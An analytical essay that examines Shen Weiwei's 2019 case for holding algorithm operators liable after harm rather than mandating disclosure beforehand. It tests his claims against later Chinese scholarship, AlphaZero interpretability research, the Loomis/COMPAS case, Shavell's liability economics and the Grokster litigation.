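# Shen Weiwei's case for holding algorithm operators accountable after harm instead of mandating transparency beforehand

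## What does Shen Weiwei propose, and what was he arguing against?

Algorithmic transparency is the idea that whoever designs or uses an algorithm should disclose how it works. It gained support among lawyers in the 2010s, when software was already being used to score borrowers, rank search results and advise American judges on sentences. In *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Algorithmic Transparency Principle"), a 2019 article in the Chinese journal Global Law Review (环球法律评论), Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟) argued that lawyers expected too much of transparency. He considers a general duty to disclose algorithms usually unworkable and seldom necessary. He thinks the law should mainly hold people accountable for what their algorithms do.

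Shen is an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, where he directs a centre for legal studies on big data and artificial intelligence. According to Kellogg College's *Dr Weiwei Shen*, he trained in law at Tsinghua University, took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute and wrote a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania on the regulation of online infringement. He and Li Xu translated *Code 2.0*, Lawrence Lessig's book on how software governs behaviour, into Chinese (2009). Shen cites the book among older works that treated disclosure as enough for understanding an algorithm, a view he calls debatable for its time and baffling today. In 2019 he and Xue Di translated "Accountable Algorithms", by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, which Shen quotes in support of his own case.

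### The Chinese debate in 2019

Shen complains that Chinese scholars constantly praised transparency but hardly ever analysed it. Some, he writes, had made it the first principle of algorithm regulation, reasoning that transparency makes an algorithm knowable and that this solves the problem. He says he wants to dampen their optimism. His footnote names four of these scholars, including Zhang Endian, who wrote on a right to have algorithms explained, and Zhang Shuling, who wrote on algorithms in the media.

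Xu Feng (徐凤, 2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of the Black Box of AI Algorithms"), collected eleven arguments for transparency, many of them about robo-advisers, programs that give investment advice. Wu Xuchuan, for instance, had warned that a robo-adviser with a secret algorithm could recommend products in which its operator had a stake. Xu also drew on Zhang Linghan for the idea of "algorithmic tyranny": automated decisions that nobody can question and that come without explanation or remedy, so that a person wrongly refused a loan or a flat has no chance of correcting the mistake.

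The field was also less united than Shen makes it sound. Xu listed seven arguments against transparency as well, described a middle camp, and took a position close to Shen's, that non-disclosure should be the rule and disclosure the exception. Xu would disclose algorithms that hold a monopoly position and those the state pays for to provide universal public services. Ding Xiaodong, in *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, likewise doubts that disclosure is always technically feasible or meaningful, and worries that users will use what they learn to game the algorithm. He would fit the rules to each kind of case. Even Zhang Shuling, whom Shen cites for the optimistic view, looks less naive on inspection, since Xu cites the same page of Zhang's article for the objection that most users could not understand a disclosed algorithm.

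### What Shen means by transparency

Shen divides regulation into ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs, and ex post rules, which deal with a decision or harm afterwards. Ex post regulation works through liability, penalties and redress, and Shen also includes audits, testing and explanation in this group. He defines algorithmic transparency as an ex ante duty on designers or users to disclose the elements of an algorithm, including its source code, input data and outputs. Unlike the older principle of open government, it binds private companies as well as public bodies. Algorithmic accountability means that those who design or use an algorithm answer for its results, whether or not anyone knows how it produced them.

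The American law professor Frank Pasquale, author of *The Black Box Society* (2015), uses "transparency" more broadly, to include audits and analysis of algorithms as well as the publication of code. Shen grants that this broader sense gives Pasquale's theory more explanatory power, and he acknowledges that Pasquale never treated disclosure as a complete cure. He rejects it because it blurs the distinction between transparency and other regulatory tools, which he expects to cause problems in both theory and practice. That is a fair reason for a narrow definition, but the narrow definition also places audits, which Pasquale counts as transparency, among the measures Shen favours, so someone could accept everything Shen writes about source code and still support much of what Pasquale wants.

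Shen credits disclosure with two benefits. First, it makes operators more accountable, because a person harmed by an inaccurate or unfair result can rely on the disclosed algorithm when bringing a claim. He sees an advantage here over human decision-makers, whose private biases are hard to detect, whereas an inspector can in principle examine a program's whole decision process. Second, disclosure serves a right to know by letting outside experts supervise the algorithm and letting the people it affects challenge its decisions as unfair or unreasonable.

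An Jincheng (安晋城, 2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("On the Layers of Algorithmic Transparency"), objects that critics such as Shen treat transparency only as a tool, which makes it dispensable once another tool does the same job. An thinks transparency has a value of its own. A borrower who doesn't know how a bank's credit algorithm judges people cannot adjust before applying or learn anything from a refusal. An considers this an interference with the person's free development that accountability cannot remedy. The objection has force because Shen's account treats the right to know mainly as a means of supervising and contesting decisions.

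Xu's survey also includes the argument that accountability depends on transparency, because nobody can allocate responsibility for an algorithmic decision without first establishing who made it and what caused it. Shen replies briefly that knowing the algorithm may help a court establish the facts of an infringement, but that accountability does not depend on it.

### A subsidiary principle

Shen argues that transparency should play a subsidiary role in regulating algorithms rather than apply universally. Disclosure may conflict with national security, public order or private rights. Even where it does not, the people who receive the code may be unable to understand it or use it to prevent harm. He compares ex post regulation to Sherlock Holmes and transparency to Dr Watson, who is sometimes useful to an investigation but does not solve the case.

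The comparison rests on a dispute between two American scholars about robots. Ryan Calo held that lawyers must first understand the technical character of robots and then regulate accordingly. Jack Balkin answered that what matters is how people use a technology and how that use shifts power between them. Shen calls the first approach essentialist and the second pragmatist, and sides with Balkin. He argues that a lawyer facing a discriminatory algorithm should ask how it came to have discriminatory consequences in practice, and leave writing the source code to engineers.

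Shen applies his argument to four examples. He says the authorities *should not* disclose the algorithm when airport screening discriminates or a missile goes astray in a test, and *need not* disclose it when an automated flight system fails or a breathalyser malfunctions. He recommends an audit afterwards for the breathalyser and accountability afterwards for the other three. He mostly leaves open how these measures would work. He points lawyers towards duties of care, causation, the liability of third parties and due process, but says he is not offering a complete scheme.

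Shen accepts disclosure in one case, that of electronic voting machines. After the disputed US presidential election of 2000, Congress promoted these machines through the Help America Vote Act of 2002, and voters began to worry that the counting centre might record their votes incorrectly or that hackers might break into the database. Shen sees no serious conflict between disclosure in this case and security, public order or private rights. Disclosure might help an intruder tamper with the count, but he believes technical safeguards and supervision can contain that risk.

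Shen gives his more interesting reason for treating voting machines differently in a footnote. Knowing how the machine counts doesn't help a voter manipulate the result by voting differently, whereas a language-test candidate who knows how the grading software works can tailor answers to it, which the system cannot control. The same criterion can be used in other cases, with disclosure being safer where knowing the rule doesn't help people beat it. But this shows only that disclosure would do little damage. Shen argues elsewhere that publishing an algorithm cannot prove that officials used it in a particular case, and a suspicious voter could say the same of a voting machine.

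### The engineers' seven principles

Shen supports his case with seven principles on algorithms, published in January 2017 by the US public policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. The table gives the content of each principle as Shen renders it in Chinese, followed by his classification. The last column, which is not his, shows when each duty could take effect.

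| Principle | Content | Shen's class | When it could take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Owners, designers and operators disclose possible biases and potential harms | Partly ex ante | Before and after release |
| Access and redress | Regulators encourage ways for those adversely affected to question decisions and obtain a remedy | Ex post | After a decision |
| Accountability | Institutions answer for decisions even if they cannot explain them | Ex post | After a decision |
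| Explanation | Institutions explain the algorithm's steps and its particular decisions | Ex post | Steps before release, decisions afterwards |
| Data provenance | Designers describe how they gathered training data and what biases may have entered; they may limit access to authorised people | Ex ante | Before release |
| Auditability | Institutions record models, data and decisions for possible audit | Ex post | Records from the start, audits at any time |
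| Validation and testing | Institutions validate models, test regularly for discrimination and publish the results | Ex post | Before and after release |

Shen concludes that engineers, who understand the technology best, prefer ex post regulation and do not put transparency at the centre. He also thinks that by writing of "possible" biases and "potential" harms, they concede that nobody can predict exactly what an algorithm will do. This is weak evidence, since almost any rule about risk uses such words. His stronger evidence is that the engineers accept limits on disclosure to protect privacy and trade secrets and to prevent people from gaming the algorithm.

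The association called its document a "Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability", which is evidence against the idea that its members thought transparency marginal. Xu, writing in the same year, read the principles quite differently, as an account of what transparency should cover: an algorithm's biases and dangers, its operating logic, its particular decisions and the sources of its data.

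Shen's division of measures into ex ante and ex post is hard to defend as it stands. Only redress and accountability have to wait for a decision. A company can test a model before releasing it, and regulators already required such tests when Shen was writing. Xu describes a 2016 South Korean programme that reviewed robo-advisers' stability, returns and security in three stages, and an Australian requirement that firms document their test plans, results and defects. Xu wanted China to admit only robo-advisers that had passed a test. Shen defines ex ante regulation as regulation that aims to prevent harm before it happens, and Xu's proposal fits that definition.

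The same distinction applies to explanations. According to the Peking University School of Transnational Law, Ding argued at a workshop in March 2023 that companies should have to give a general explanation in advance to reduce distrust of automated decisions.

The misclassification weakens Shen's general claim about ex ante regulation more than his objection to compulsory advance disclosure. He writes that ex ante regulation in general is usually the worse choice for algorithms, but he can hold that view and still welcome tests only if he counts every test as ex post. His objection to disclosure survives because none of the seven principles, as he renders them, requires anyone to publish source code. Xu makes a distinction that would have suited Shen's argument better, between tools that work by supplying information, such as disclosure and filing with a regulator, and tools that check the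 algorithm itself, such as review and testing.

### Shen's later work

Shen spoke at the same 2023 workshop and began with China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, which were issued in December 2021 and took effect in March 2022. He divided algorithmic discrimination into two kinds, one from computation and one from data, and urged researchers and supervisors to concentrate on the second. The School of Transnational Law reports that he also wanted remedies to shift from the courts to administrative departments. In 2019 he had drawn on both private and public law without choosing between courts and agencies.

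Later that year, in *技術避風港的實踐及法理反思* ("Technology Safe Harbours: Practice and Jurisprudential Reflections"), Shen (沈, 2023) argued that China puts heavy pressure on platforms by defining their responsibility broadly, yet has not solved problems such as piracy, data leaks and online abuse. He finds the system too crude and its incentives for technical measures too weak, and he wants regulators to rebuild platform liability around "technology safe harbours". Dai Xin (2023), in *Safe Harbor Rules as Legal Technology*, describes a safe harbour as a limited and conditional path to compliance for people otherwise subject to general liability. On that description, a platform that adopted approved technical measures would presumably gain some protection if harm still occurred.

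This scheme still relies mainly on liability, as Shen's 2019 article did. But a safe harbour works only if platforms can find out beforehand what will protect them, so the proposal gives rules made in advance a larger role than the article did. Shen also published a book, *The Myth of Internet Regulation*, in 2024. The proposal does not amount to a change of mind about disclosure, and he is not known to have withdrawn or revised his 2019 thesis on transparency between 2020 and 2026.

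## Would disclosing an algorithm be possible, and would it help?

Shen gives disclosure only a secondary role for two reasons. Disclosure often conflicts with other interests the law protects, and it often does little good, because people don't understand what is disclosed or because an algorithm they do understand fails anyway.

### Three conflicts

Shen's main example of a conflict with national security is airport screening. Most international airports use an algorithm to select some passengers for stricter searches. The public might demand to see the algorithm if they suspected it of singling out a particular group. Shen objects that disclosing it would also let terrorists work out how to avoid selection, or how many attempts they would need before one succeeded. He expects security to take priority because it usually carries more weight in law than the reasons for transparency.

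How much the terrorists would gain from disclosure depends on the rule. If the program picks one passenger in twenty at random, someone who knows this still faces a one-in-twenty chance of a search. Knowing the rule helps when the program selects people for certain traits, since a group can then send someone who lacks them. But these are also the programs that travellers have most reason to suspect of discrimination. So disclosure does conflict with security, but in fewer cases than Shen suggests.

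His best example concerns social order. Google once published the criteria behind PageRank, its early method of ranking websites. A page ranked higher if more pages linked to it, and a link counted for more if it came from a page that itself ranked high. Content farms, phishing sites and others used these criteria to climb the results, and people found it harder to get what they were searching for. Google then disclosed less and less, and secretly changed the criteria it had already published. Shen concludes that this secrecy ended up protecting the quality of the public's searches. It has not stopped the manipulation, though, because specialists still infer the ranking rules by trial and error, which is slower and costs more than reading them.

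Private rights conflict with disclosure most often in lending, credit scoring and medicine, where firms owe their customers confidentiality and algorithms use personal data. Shen adds that lenders have resisted disclosure by invoking patents, copyright, trade secrets and even trademarks. Of these, trade secrecy is the serious obstacle, because a trade secret loses its protection once it is public. Inventors must publish an invention to patent it, and copyright still protects a text after publication. An, who defends transparency, accepts that publishing some models would infringe trade secrets and intellectual property or help people game them.

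### Showing the algorithm only to regulators

All these examples concern disclosure to the public. In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, distinguished two kinds of disclosure. Under "audit transparency", regulators get access to a system's design, training data and outcomes. Under "operational transparency", the people the system evaluates learn its criteria.

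Talbert considers operational transparency risky when the people being judged have a strong incentive to beat the system, when they can work out how inputs affect decisions, and when the system measures something different from what the institution wants to know. All three conditions hold for search rankings and for credit scores, where an industry helps borrowers raise their scores without making them more creditworthy. In such cases Talbert would disclose the details only to regulators, auditors and qualified researchers working in secure settings, much as the US Census Bureau already does with confidential data. The people affected would still learn that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used.

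This answers most of the PageRank objection, since a regulator has no website to promote. It also answers much of the airport objection, because an inspector can check a screening program for bias without publishing it. Shen considered the idea only briefly, when he discussed the engineers' principle that designers may limit access to authorised people. He replied that selective disclosure can ease the tension but cannot resolve every conflict.

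He doesn't say which conflicts would remain, but inspectors can leak secrets, and a hospital may have no right to pass patients' records even to an agency. A borrower who wants to challenge a refusal also learns less, a drawback that Talbert admits. These are good reasons to design access carefully, but they don't show that disclosure to regulators is usually unworkable. Shen's argument about feasibility is therefore mostly an argument against publication.

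### Who can read the code?

In considering whether disclosure would help, Shen distinguishes disclosing an algorithm from making it knowable (算法可知), which means that people understand it. The simplest obstacle to understanding is that judges, jurors, police officers and most of the public cannot read source code. They can turn to experts, but Shen warns that this costs money and can introduce errors.

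A company can make matters worse by releasing so much irrelevant material that the important part is hard to find, which Shen calls obfuscating disclosure (干扰性披露). He compares it to firms that bury investigators under tens of thousands of documents, and notes that Frank Pasquale had described the same tactic. But this is a weak reason for not requiring disclosure at all, because the law could regulate how companies disclose, for instance by prescribing a format and penalising padding.

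Experts also struggle to understand complex algorithms. Engineers usually handle a large system by dividing it into modules, explaining each one and then combining the explanations. Shen objects that modules can affect each other in ways that engineers admit they cannot predict, especially when a program relies on outside services. He also thinks this method may fail unless the designers planned for it from the start.

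He adds that even simple algorithms can be unknowable, and wrongly cites Rice's theorem as proof that this is true of a certain class of them. The theorem concerns what programs do, for example whether a program ever outputs zero. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

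The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had a method for deciding whether any given program ever outputs zero. Take a program P and an input x, and write a new program that runs P on x and then, if P stops, outputs zero. The new program outputs zero only if P stops on x, so the supposed method would also decide whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. The same construction works for other non-trivial properties.

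The theorem rules out a universal method, but people can still prove things about particular programs, including practical ones. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a realistic compiler that translates code written in the programming language C into instructions a machine can run. Researchers proved it correct in 2005.

Proofs like this have long been expensive. In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that the cost of writing verified code kept the technique rare in production. But Galois argued in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can automate the hardest parts and open the technique to non-experts, though as a verification firm it has a commercial interest.

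Shen's point about skill and cost is weaker to the extent that AI takes over this work, at least for ordinary code. A regulator or claimant has less need to read a program line by line if a machine can check it. But somebody still has to specify exactly what the program should do, and "must not crash" is much easier to specify than "must not discriminate".

### Systems that learn

Machine learning systems are harder to disclose than conventional programs because they derive their rules from data instead of having engineers write them. Shen thinks engineers keep more control in supervised learning, where they choose the training examples, than in unsupervised or reinforcement learning. He also argues that if a model keeps learning, any disclosure is out of date as soon as it appears. His examples are advertising systems, which adjust to each click, and spam filters that use the constantly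 updated Spamhaus blacklist.

These examples show that systems change, but not that nobody can understand them. Anyone with access to a blacklist can read it at a given moment, even if it is different an hour later. A company can also save the version of a model it used in a disputed decision, and many models stop learning before anyone uses them. The type of training is also a poor guide to how opaque a model is. An describes K-means clustering, an unsupervised method that sorts data points around centres. Its basic idea is easy to follow, although it picks its starting points at random. A deep neural network can be far more opaque, even if its engineers trained it on examples they labelled themselves.

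An thinks technical progress has made the black-box objection outdated. Many models, such as linear regression and simple decision trees, are transparent from the start, and An writes that these are used far more widely than the black boxes sceptics cite. For the others, An relies on explanation techniques. One builds a simple model that approximates part of a complicated one. Another, counterfactual explanation, makes small changes to an input, such as a credit card applicant's details, to see whether the system would then accept the application. An answers Shen's point about constant change by citing methods that infer a reinforcement learner's goals from its behaviour and predict how it will respond to new conditions.

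Such techniques could help a rejected applicant without showing them the source code. Still, An goes too far in concluding that the technical objection plainly fails. A simple model can misrepresent the complicated one it approximates, and a counterfactual shows the applicant what would have changed the result but not how the model reached it.

Shen's most striking example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Shen reasons that its engineers, who were only amateurs at the game, could not have explained its every move, because if they could, they might have been world champions themselves. But understanding a move is easier than finding it, and amateurs can often follow commentary on games between stronger players.

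Researchers have tested the idea on AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not have.

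AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. At each step $t$, Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred, $z_t^+$, and along a worse one, $z_t^-$. They then searched for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step. The idea is that such a vector picks out something the preferred continuation has more of. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn from it and if it contained information missing from human games.

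Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, by showing them positions in which AlphaZero had applied them. In one position, most players would press an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero moved its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. Afterwards, all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often, and their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points, according to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The researchers call this part of their work preliminary, and four players is a very small sample.

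So people can learn at least some of the concepts a superhuman program uses, which Shen's example implies they cannot. But the study also partly supports him, because the researchers needed full access to the network and some of the best chess players alive as pupils, and they still found the concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying them. A court examining a credit model could not expect that kind of help. Some models are also harder to study this way than others. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found that the early layers of another grandmaster-level program encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. Shen's distinction between disclosing an algorithm and understanding it holds up better for models like this than for ordinary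 code.

### When an understood algorithm still fails

Shen argues that even people who understood an algorithm could miss its faults. He cites Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read data from a server's memory. Anyone could read the code, yet nobody discovered the flaw for two years. Heartbleed is a good counterexample to the open-source slogan, quoted in one of Shen's footnotes, that enough eyes will find any bug. Openness may still have helped, since nobody knows how long the flaw would have lasted in secret code. Heartbleed was also a memory error, a type of fault that formal proofs can rule out for the programs they cover.

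An algorithm can also fail because of conditions outside it. A flight-control program has to respond to wind, speed and the angle of the aircraft, and engineers cannot foresee exactly how these will combine. Shen cites two recent Boeing crashes, which he blames on a failed algorithm, as proof that transparency cannot effectively prevent such failures. But that algorithm was not transparent, so the crashes can't prove this.

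An draws the opposite lesson from the same 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, the automatic anti-stall system behind both accidents, and pilots could hardly work well with a system they did not know about. An's reading fits the first crash better than the second, because Boeing told airlines about MCAS before the second. Still, the pilots had lacked a plain description of the system, so the case supports a duty to inform users even if publishing source code would have achieved nothing.

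Shen's last concern is interference while an algorithm is in use. A breathalyser may run a sound program and still give an unfair result because its probe is old or a police officer misuses it. He also quotes Joshua Kroll and his colleagues, who observed that a person picked out for a search may wonder whether officials applied the published rule. These are sound points, but one of the remedies Shen lists in a footnote, the cryptographic commitment, has to start before any decision. An agency commits to a rule by publishing a sealed record of it, and can later prove that it followed the rule without having to reveal it.

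Shen attributes the same doubt to Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him after seeing a report from COMPAS, a program that rated his risk of reoffending as high. According to Shen, Loomis argued that he would question whether the published rules were the ones used in his case, however transparent COMPAS was.

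Loomis actually complained that there were no published rules, because the developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, his lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), wrote that the defence could not test the program's conclusions "because how it draws those conclusions is secret". In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court listed his three due process complaints: that secrecy kept him from checking the score's accuracy, that the sentence was not individual, and that COMPAS took gender into account. His petition to the US Supreme Court, which refused to hear the case in June 2017, also put secrecy first, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records. Shen gets this right elsewhere in his article, where he cites the case as an example of a company invoking trade secrecy.

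The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without ordering disclosure. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge, and that the scores were based largely on answers about his criminal history, which he could check. But it barred judges from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether to keep an offender in the community. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method was secret, that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised concerns about racial bias.

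Shen could have made better use of the case. It shows a court managing without disclosure, but it is weak evidence that warnings are enough, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also cited an analysis by ProPublica, a news organisation, which examined the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed the finding, but ProPublica had tested the results without knowing the formula, which is the kind of check Shen favours.

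Loomis could not have learned from ProPublica's method how COMPAS arrived at his own score. He wanted to know how the program weighed the factors in his record, and a lawyer could have used a short explanation of that without reading source code.

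## Is accountability after harm cheaper and more effective?

Even where disclosure would help someone like Loomis, it may cost more than it is worth. Shen starts from the rule that lawmakers should prefer ex ante regulation when preventing a harm costs less than the harm itself. He argues that disclosure is an expensive way to prevent harm, especially with machine learning, and that nobody can be sure it works. Accountability looks cheaper to him because a court can assign responsibility for a result without settling technical details that are hard to establish and may not matter. It is also easier to find out what someone did and what resulted after the event than before it, especially if the algorithm is complex.

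Shen says he has no room for a detailed cost-benefit analysis, and he gives no figures. He concedes that disclosure would become cheaper if people could again understand algorithms as well as they did in the early days. But in 2019 he thought the opposite was happening, because deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was making transparency more costly. Pioneers of deep learning had just received computing's Turing Award for this work. Tools for explaining and checking programs have improved since then, so by his own reasoning the case for disclosure is now somewhat stronger, at least for the programs these tools can handle.

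His starting rule, that somebody should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents, also doesn't show that accountability after harm is the better approach. Lawmakers could get the precaution taken either by ordering it in advance or by making firms pay for harm afterwards.

### Shavell's four factors

Shen takes the rule from a 2004 textbook by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School who has written about this choice since the 1980s. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that should decide it:

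- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether those who cause harm can pay for all of it
- how likely they are to escape being sued
- what each system costs to run.

The first factor usually favours liability for algorithms, because a company knows its own system better than a regulator does and can choose its own precautions. The second and third can favour regulation. A start-up with few assets has little to lose from a large claim, and a job applicant rejected by a program rarely learns that it treated similar people better. Shavell thought liability suited the typical accident and direct regulation suited serious hazards to health or the environment. Like pollution, algorithmic discrimination can spread losses over many people who cannot easily trace them.

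The fourth factor supports Shen's case most. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, imagined a rule requiring restaurants to install sprinklers, which cut the risk of fire from 4% to 1%. If checking a restaurant costs $500, inspectors who visit every restaurant spend that on each one. A court checks only after a fire, so its expected cost is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. Random inspections narrow the gap but don't close it. Sprinklers reduce the number of fires that courts must look into, whereas inspectors have to keep visiting even if every restaurant complies.

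This is a better cost argument than the one Shen gives. But the model assumes that restaurants can pay and that courts establish the facts as cheaply and accurately as inspectors. Shavell warned that an accident may destroy the evidence, and that liability deters less when firms cannot pay or victims cannot prove what caused their loss. He therefore expected countries would generally need regulation as well. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he had already found that either liability or regulation could be the better choice and that using both was generally best. Shen does not discuss firms that cannot pay or victims who never sue.

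Shavell also argued in 2012 that a firm that has complied with regulations should still be open to a negligence claim, because courts can examine its conduct in more detail than regulators can. This argument counts against Shen's later proposal for safe harbours if the proposal would fully protect platforms that adopt approved technical measures.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that what a court needs to know depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, and the court need only observe the harm. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took too little care, so the court must determine both the appropriate level of care and the level taken. Shen's claim that accountability doesn't depend on knowing the algorithm is closest to true under strict liability, though even there a victim must show that the algorithm caused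 the loss. But he recommends that lawyers work with duties of care, and a court can hardly decide whether a company tested its program properly without learning something about it.

### How disclosure can make liability work

In an invented example, a company's algorithm has a 10% chance of causing ¥10m of harm, and a precaution costing ¥0.4m would reduce the chance to 2%. The precaution would cut expected harm by ¥0.8m, from ¥1m to ¥0.2m. That is twice what it costs, so the company ought to take it.

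Suppose the company is strictly liable, but victims obtain compensation for only a share $q$ of harms, because some never discover what happened and others cannot prove it. If the company cares only about its own costs, it takes the precaution when, in millions of yuan,

$$q \times (0.10 - 0.02) \times 10 > 0.4,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 50%. The table shows what happens on either side of that line and what changes if a court awards more than the harm.

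| Share of harms compensated | Damages | What the company saves by taking the precaution | Does it take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | ¥10m | ¥0.24m | No |
| 60% | ¥10m | ¥0.48m | Yes |
| 30% | ¥20m | ¥0.48m | Yes |
| 30% | ¥20m, but the company has only ¥12m | About ¥0.29m | No |

*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) makes the general point that liability gives weaker incentives the more likely injurers are to escape suit. Disclosure can strengthen those incentives by giving victims evidence. If it raised the share of harms that lead to compensation from 30% to 60%, the company would take the precaution, and its chance of paying compensation would fall from 3% to 1.2% because there would be far fewer harms. Shen treats disclosure and liability mainly as rivals, but in this example liability would not lead the company to take the precaution without disclosure.

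Disclosure would not always help this much, because some algorithms are hard to understand. It also need not be public, since a claimant or a court-appointed expert could use it. Higher damages achieve the same result without any disclosure, provided the company can pay them. Compulsory insurance could cover what the company can't pay, and Shen himself recalls that American jurists responded to industrial accidents a century ago with insurance law as well as tort law.

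### From Napster to Grokster

Shen's main precedent is American litigation over peer-to-peer software, which lets people copy files directly from each other's computers. The software moves files efficiently, but people mostly used it to exchange pirated music and films. Copyright owners sued the companies that distributed it under established rules about responsibility for other people's infringements. Shen sees the litigation as a mature example of accountability because it dealt with the misuse of an algorithm without requiring anyone to publish the algorithm first.

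Copyright owners won nearly all the early cases, including those against Napster and Aimster, according to the US Congressional Research Service. Napster kept a central index of its users' files. Two later companies, Grokster and StreamCast, had no central servers, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour, partly because this design kept them from knowing about particular infringements. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in 2005. Shen concludes that the difference between centralised and decentralised designs, which transparency could have clarified, no longer mattered. On his reading, the judges cared only whether the consequences amounted to contributory infringement.

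He is right that the design didn't decide the case, but the Court based its decision on intent, not on the consequences alone. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright. In 1984 the Court had refused to hold Sony liable merely for selling video recorders knowing that some buyers would use them to infringe, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses. The Court said this earlier ruling did not protect a company that actively encouraged infringement.

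Some of the evidence of intent came from discovery, in which American litigants must give each other relevant material. The Court wrote that discovery revealed how the software worked and what the companies wanted to do. In an internal email, a StreamCast executive planned to capture Napster's 32 million users if a court shut Napster down. StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued" because that was the best way to attract publicity.

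The copyright owners might have succeeded without these documents. The Court also relied on advertisements aimed at Napster's users, a newsletter in which Grokster promoted access to popular copyrighted music, and the failure of both companies to develop filters. It added that both companies' advertising revenue grew as more people used their software. The internal documents mattered most against StreamCast. The Court called the evidence against Grokster "sparser but revealing", and anyone could see much of it. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding either company liable.

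So the case supports Shen's view that courts don't need published source code. It gives weaker support to the idea that they don't need inside information, since the judges relied heavily on material the companies had to hand over. Shen can accept this because he objects to disclosure in advance, but courts can obtain through discovery only what a company has recorded and kept.

The case also shows that outsiders can test a system without its source code. A statistician working for the copyright owners searched one of the networks and found that nearly 90% of the available files were copyrighted, a figure the companies disputed. But StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of those it believed were monitoring its networks, so outside tests may need legal protection if regulators are to rely on them.

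Film studios and record companies are unusual victims because they knew that people were copying their work and could afford years of litigation. A borrower with a wrong credit score is in a much worse position on Shavell's third factor. Shen also can't attribute the drop in piracy to liability alone, because he says that convenient streaming services helped by making legal copies cheap.

The precedent has also become narrower. In March 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers whom copyright owners had repeatedly reported for piracy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a company now commits contributory infringement only if it encourages infringement or provides a service tailored to it, so knowing about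 the infringement isn't enough. This makes internal evidence of intent more valuable and the doctrine a poor model for algorithms that unintentionally discriminate or fail.

### Calo, Balkin and Shen's verdicts

Shen draws a general lesson about law and technology from the file-sharing cases and explains it through Jack Balkin's side of the debate with Ryan Calo about robots. According to Shen, Balkin told Calo that nearly all modern American lawyers, Calo included, are heirs to the legal realism of Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who understood law through its social functions. A realist therefore looks at how people use a technology, often in ways its makers never intended, and at who gains power as a result.

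File sharing fits Balkin's view well. Developers added playback and other features because people wanted pirated films, and piracy declined partly because streaming was an easier alternative. A lawyer could not have predicted either development from how the software transfers files. Shen concludes that lawyers should study such changes and the rights and duties they affect. He considers the demand for transparency essentialist because it concerns what an algorithm is, and accountability pragmatic because it concerns what the algorithm does to people.

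This pairing is too simple. A bank has less power over borrowers if it must explain its refusals, so someone who shares Balkin's interest in power could support disclosure for that reason. Lawyers may also need technical facts, such as whether a program uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, to establish a social effect. Shen accepts that lawyers need some knowledge of technology and warns only against overstating its importance.

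Shen anticipates the objection that a focus on results would neglect how programs are designed. He answers that liability pushes companies to improve their designs, and cites the child-protection software developed after the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the cases that followed. But that law requires websites aimed at children to post a notice of the data they collect and, in most cases, to get parents' consent before collecting it. His example therefore combines penalties afterwards with duties beforehand, including a duty to disclose.

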